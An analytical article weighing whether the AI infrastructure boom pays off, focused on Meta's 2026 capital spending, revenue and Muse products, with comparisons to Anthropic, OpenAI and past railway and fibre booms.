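In Davos, Bosworth had defended the wider industry's spending by comparing it to railways and telecom fibre, which he argued were worth building even though many of their builders failed. He expected AI to be worth its cost over 30 years. According to The Decoder, his confidence rested on continuing gains in specialised tasks.

History partly supports this. Investors can lose everything on a railway or cable that people then use for decades. But people remember the railway and fibre booms because the results proved useful, so these examples can't show how often infrastructure booms produce something useful.

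AI equipment also ages faster than a railway line or a buried cable, which can last for decades. Companies replace their AI chips after a few years, though the buildings, the power connections and some of the knowledge gained from training models last longer. An AI data center builder that goes bankrupt in year five may still leave behind much less than a railway company would.

Even if AI is worth more to society than it costs, the companies that build it may not profit. Suppose they spend $100 billion on a service that people would value at $300 billion, but competition keeps prices so low that customers pay only $80 billion. Customers are then $220 billion better off and the builders lose $20 billion, so society gains $200 billion overall. Bosworth seems to have accepted this distinction, since he predicted that some of the companies would win and others would lose. His argument therefore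 justifies the AI boom as a whole better than it justifies investing in any one company.

Investors also give up other returns while they wait. If they could earn 8% a year elsewhere, $100 invested today would have to return about $1,006 in year 30 to match that (100 × 1.08³⁰). An investment that only earned back its cost by then would be a poor one, so whether the spending is "worth it over 30 years" depends heavily on when the money arrives.

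The link between AI's gains and specialised tasks is a particular problem for Meta. Models have kept improving on clinicians' questions, although the evidence for recent progress in law is thinner. Hospitals and law firms may pay well for those gains, but Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta's major focus was "100%" on consumers. He said Anthropic, and increasingly OpenAI, were pursuing business customers "because that's where the money is". Specialised gains could therefore make AI a good investment in general but not for Meta.

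Meta has two possible answers. It can use stronger models to improve its advertising, and Zuckerberg said on a call in October that it was already testing Muse Wonder on its recommendation and advertising systems. It can also sell the use of its models to businesses. On the same call, three months after Bosworth had distinguished Meta from its business-focused rivals, Zuckerberg announced a business platform that would move Meta into their market. He said that once Meta has paid the large fixed cost of training a model, it should sell as much profitable use of the model as possible.

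### What Meta spends and earns

*Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's capital spending, which goes to long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and that the company expected $135 billion to $145 billion for the full year. Free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion over the same period.

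| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $63.1 billion |
| Other revenue from its apps, mainly paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions | $1.1 billion |
| Reality Labs revenue | $0.4 billion |
| Capital spending | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$2.1 billion |

None of these lines shows income from AI separately. AI subscriptions, smart glasses and other products that people or businesses buy directly are all part of the $1.5 billion in non-advertising income, and much of that comes from WhatsApp messages and virtual-reality headsets.

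Meta argues that AI already makes money through its older business. It has told investors that AI makes people spend more time on its apps and makes advertisements work better, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元* (2026). The argument is plausible. Advertising revenue grew 26% in a year, as Meta showed 10% more advertisements and their average price rose 14%. One improvement to Instagram's video recommendations raised viewing time by more than 4%.

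But Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, also credited a stronger economy for the higher prices. No one outside Meta can tell how much the company would have earned without its recent AI spending. A system that chooses videos is different from a chatbot, so higher advertising revenue doesn't show that Muse Spark or Muse Wonder has paid for itself.

Meta plans to earn money from Muse through subscriptions and through fees from businesses when it helps them make a sale. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that more than a quarter of Muse's users did something related to shopping and that the average order was over $200. If 2.5 million people each placed one $200 order a month and Meta kept 5%, Muse would bring in $300 million a year, about 0.2% of Meta's 2026 capital spending. If Muse had a billion users and a quarter of them ordered at that rate, it would bring in $30 billion a year.

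The order rate and the fee are invented, and people in poorer countries would probably spend less than Americans and Canadians. The equipment will also last more than a year and support advertising, so Muse doesn't have to pay for all of it. But the example shows why Meta needs an enormous number of users. Muse is expensive to run for now, but Zuckerberg expected it to use computing power more than ten times as efficiently within a year and thought it could become very profitable within several years.

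Meta had begun to save money elsewhere by slowing its investment in virtual reality. It expected Reality Labs to lose about $15 billion in 2027. It also planned a new class of shares, which it could use to raise money.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue growth is the best evidence that customers will pay for more capable models. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That fits Bosworth's view that business customers have the money. But Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, so its fast revenue growth had not produced a steady profit.

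OpenAI's annualised revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had been roughly flat for two months, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarised. Revenue may have stalled because consumers saw too little improvement to pay for, or because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. The total also includes sales to businesses, so it doesn't show how spending by ordinary subscribers changed.

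These figures can't settle a claim about 30 years, because they cover only a few months and measure what customers pay, not what society gains. Much of the equipment is also too new to have earned back its cost. An S&P Global analyst quoted by Gerut expects spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. Revenue would have to keep growing for years to justify that, and neither Anthropic's boom nor OpenAI's flat autumn shows whether it will. Investors judging telecom fibre at the height of the boom in 1999 would have been far too hopeful about the companies that laid it, and in 2002, after the crash, they might have missed how useful the cables would become.
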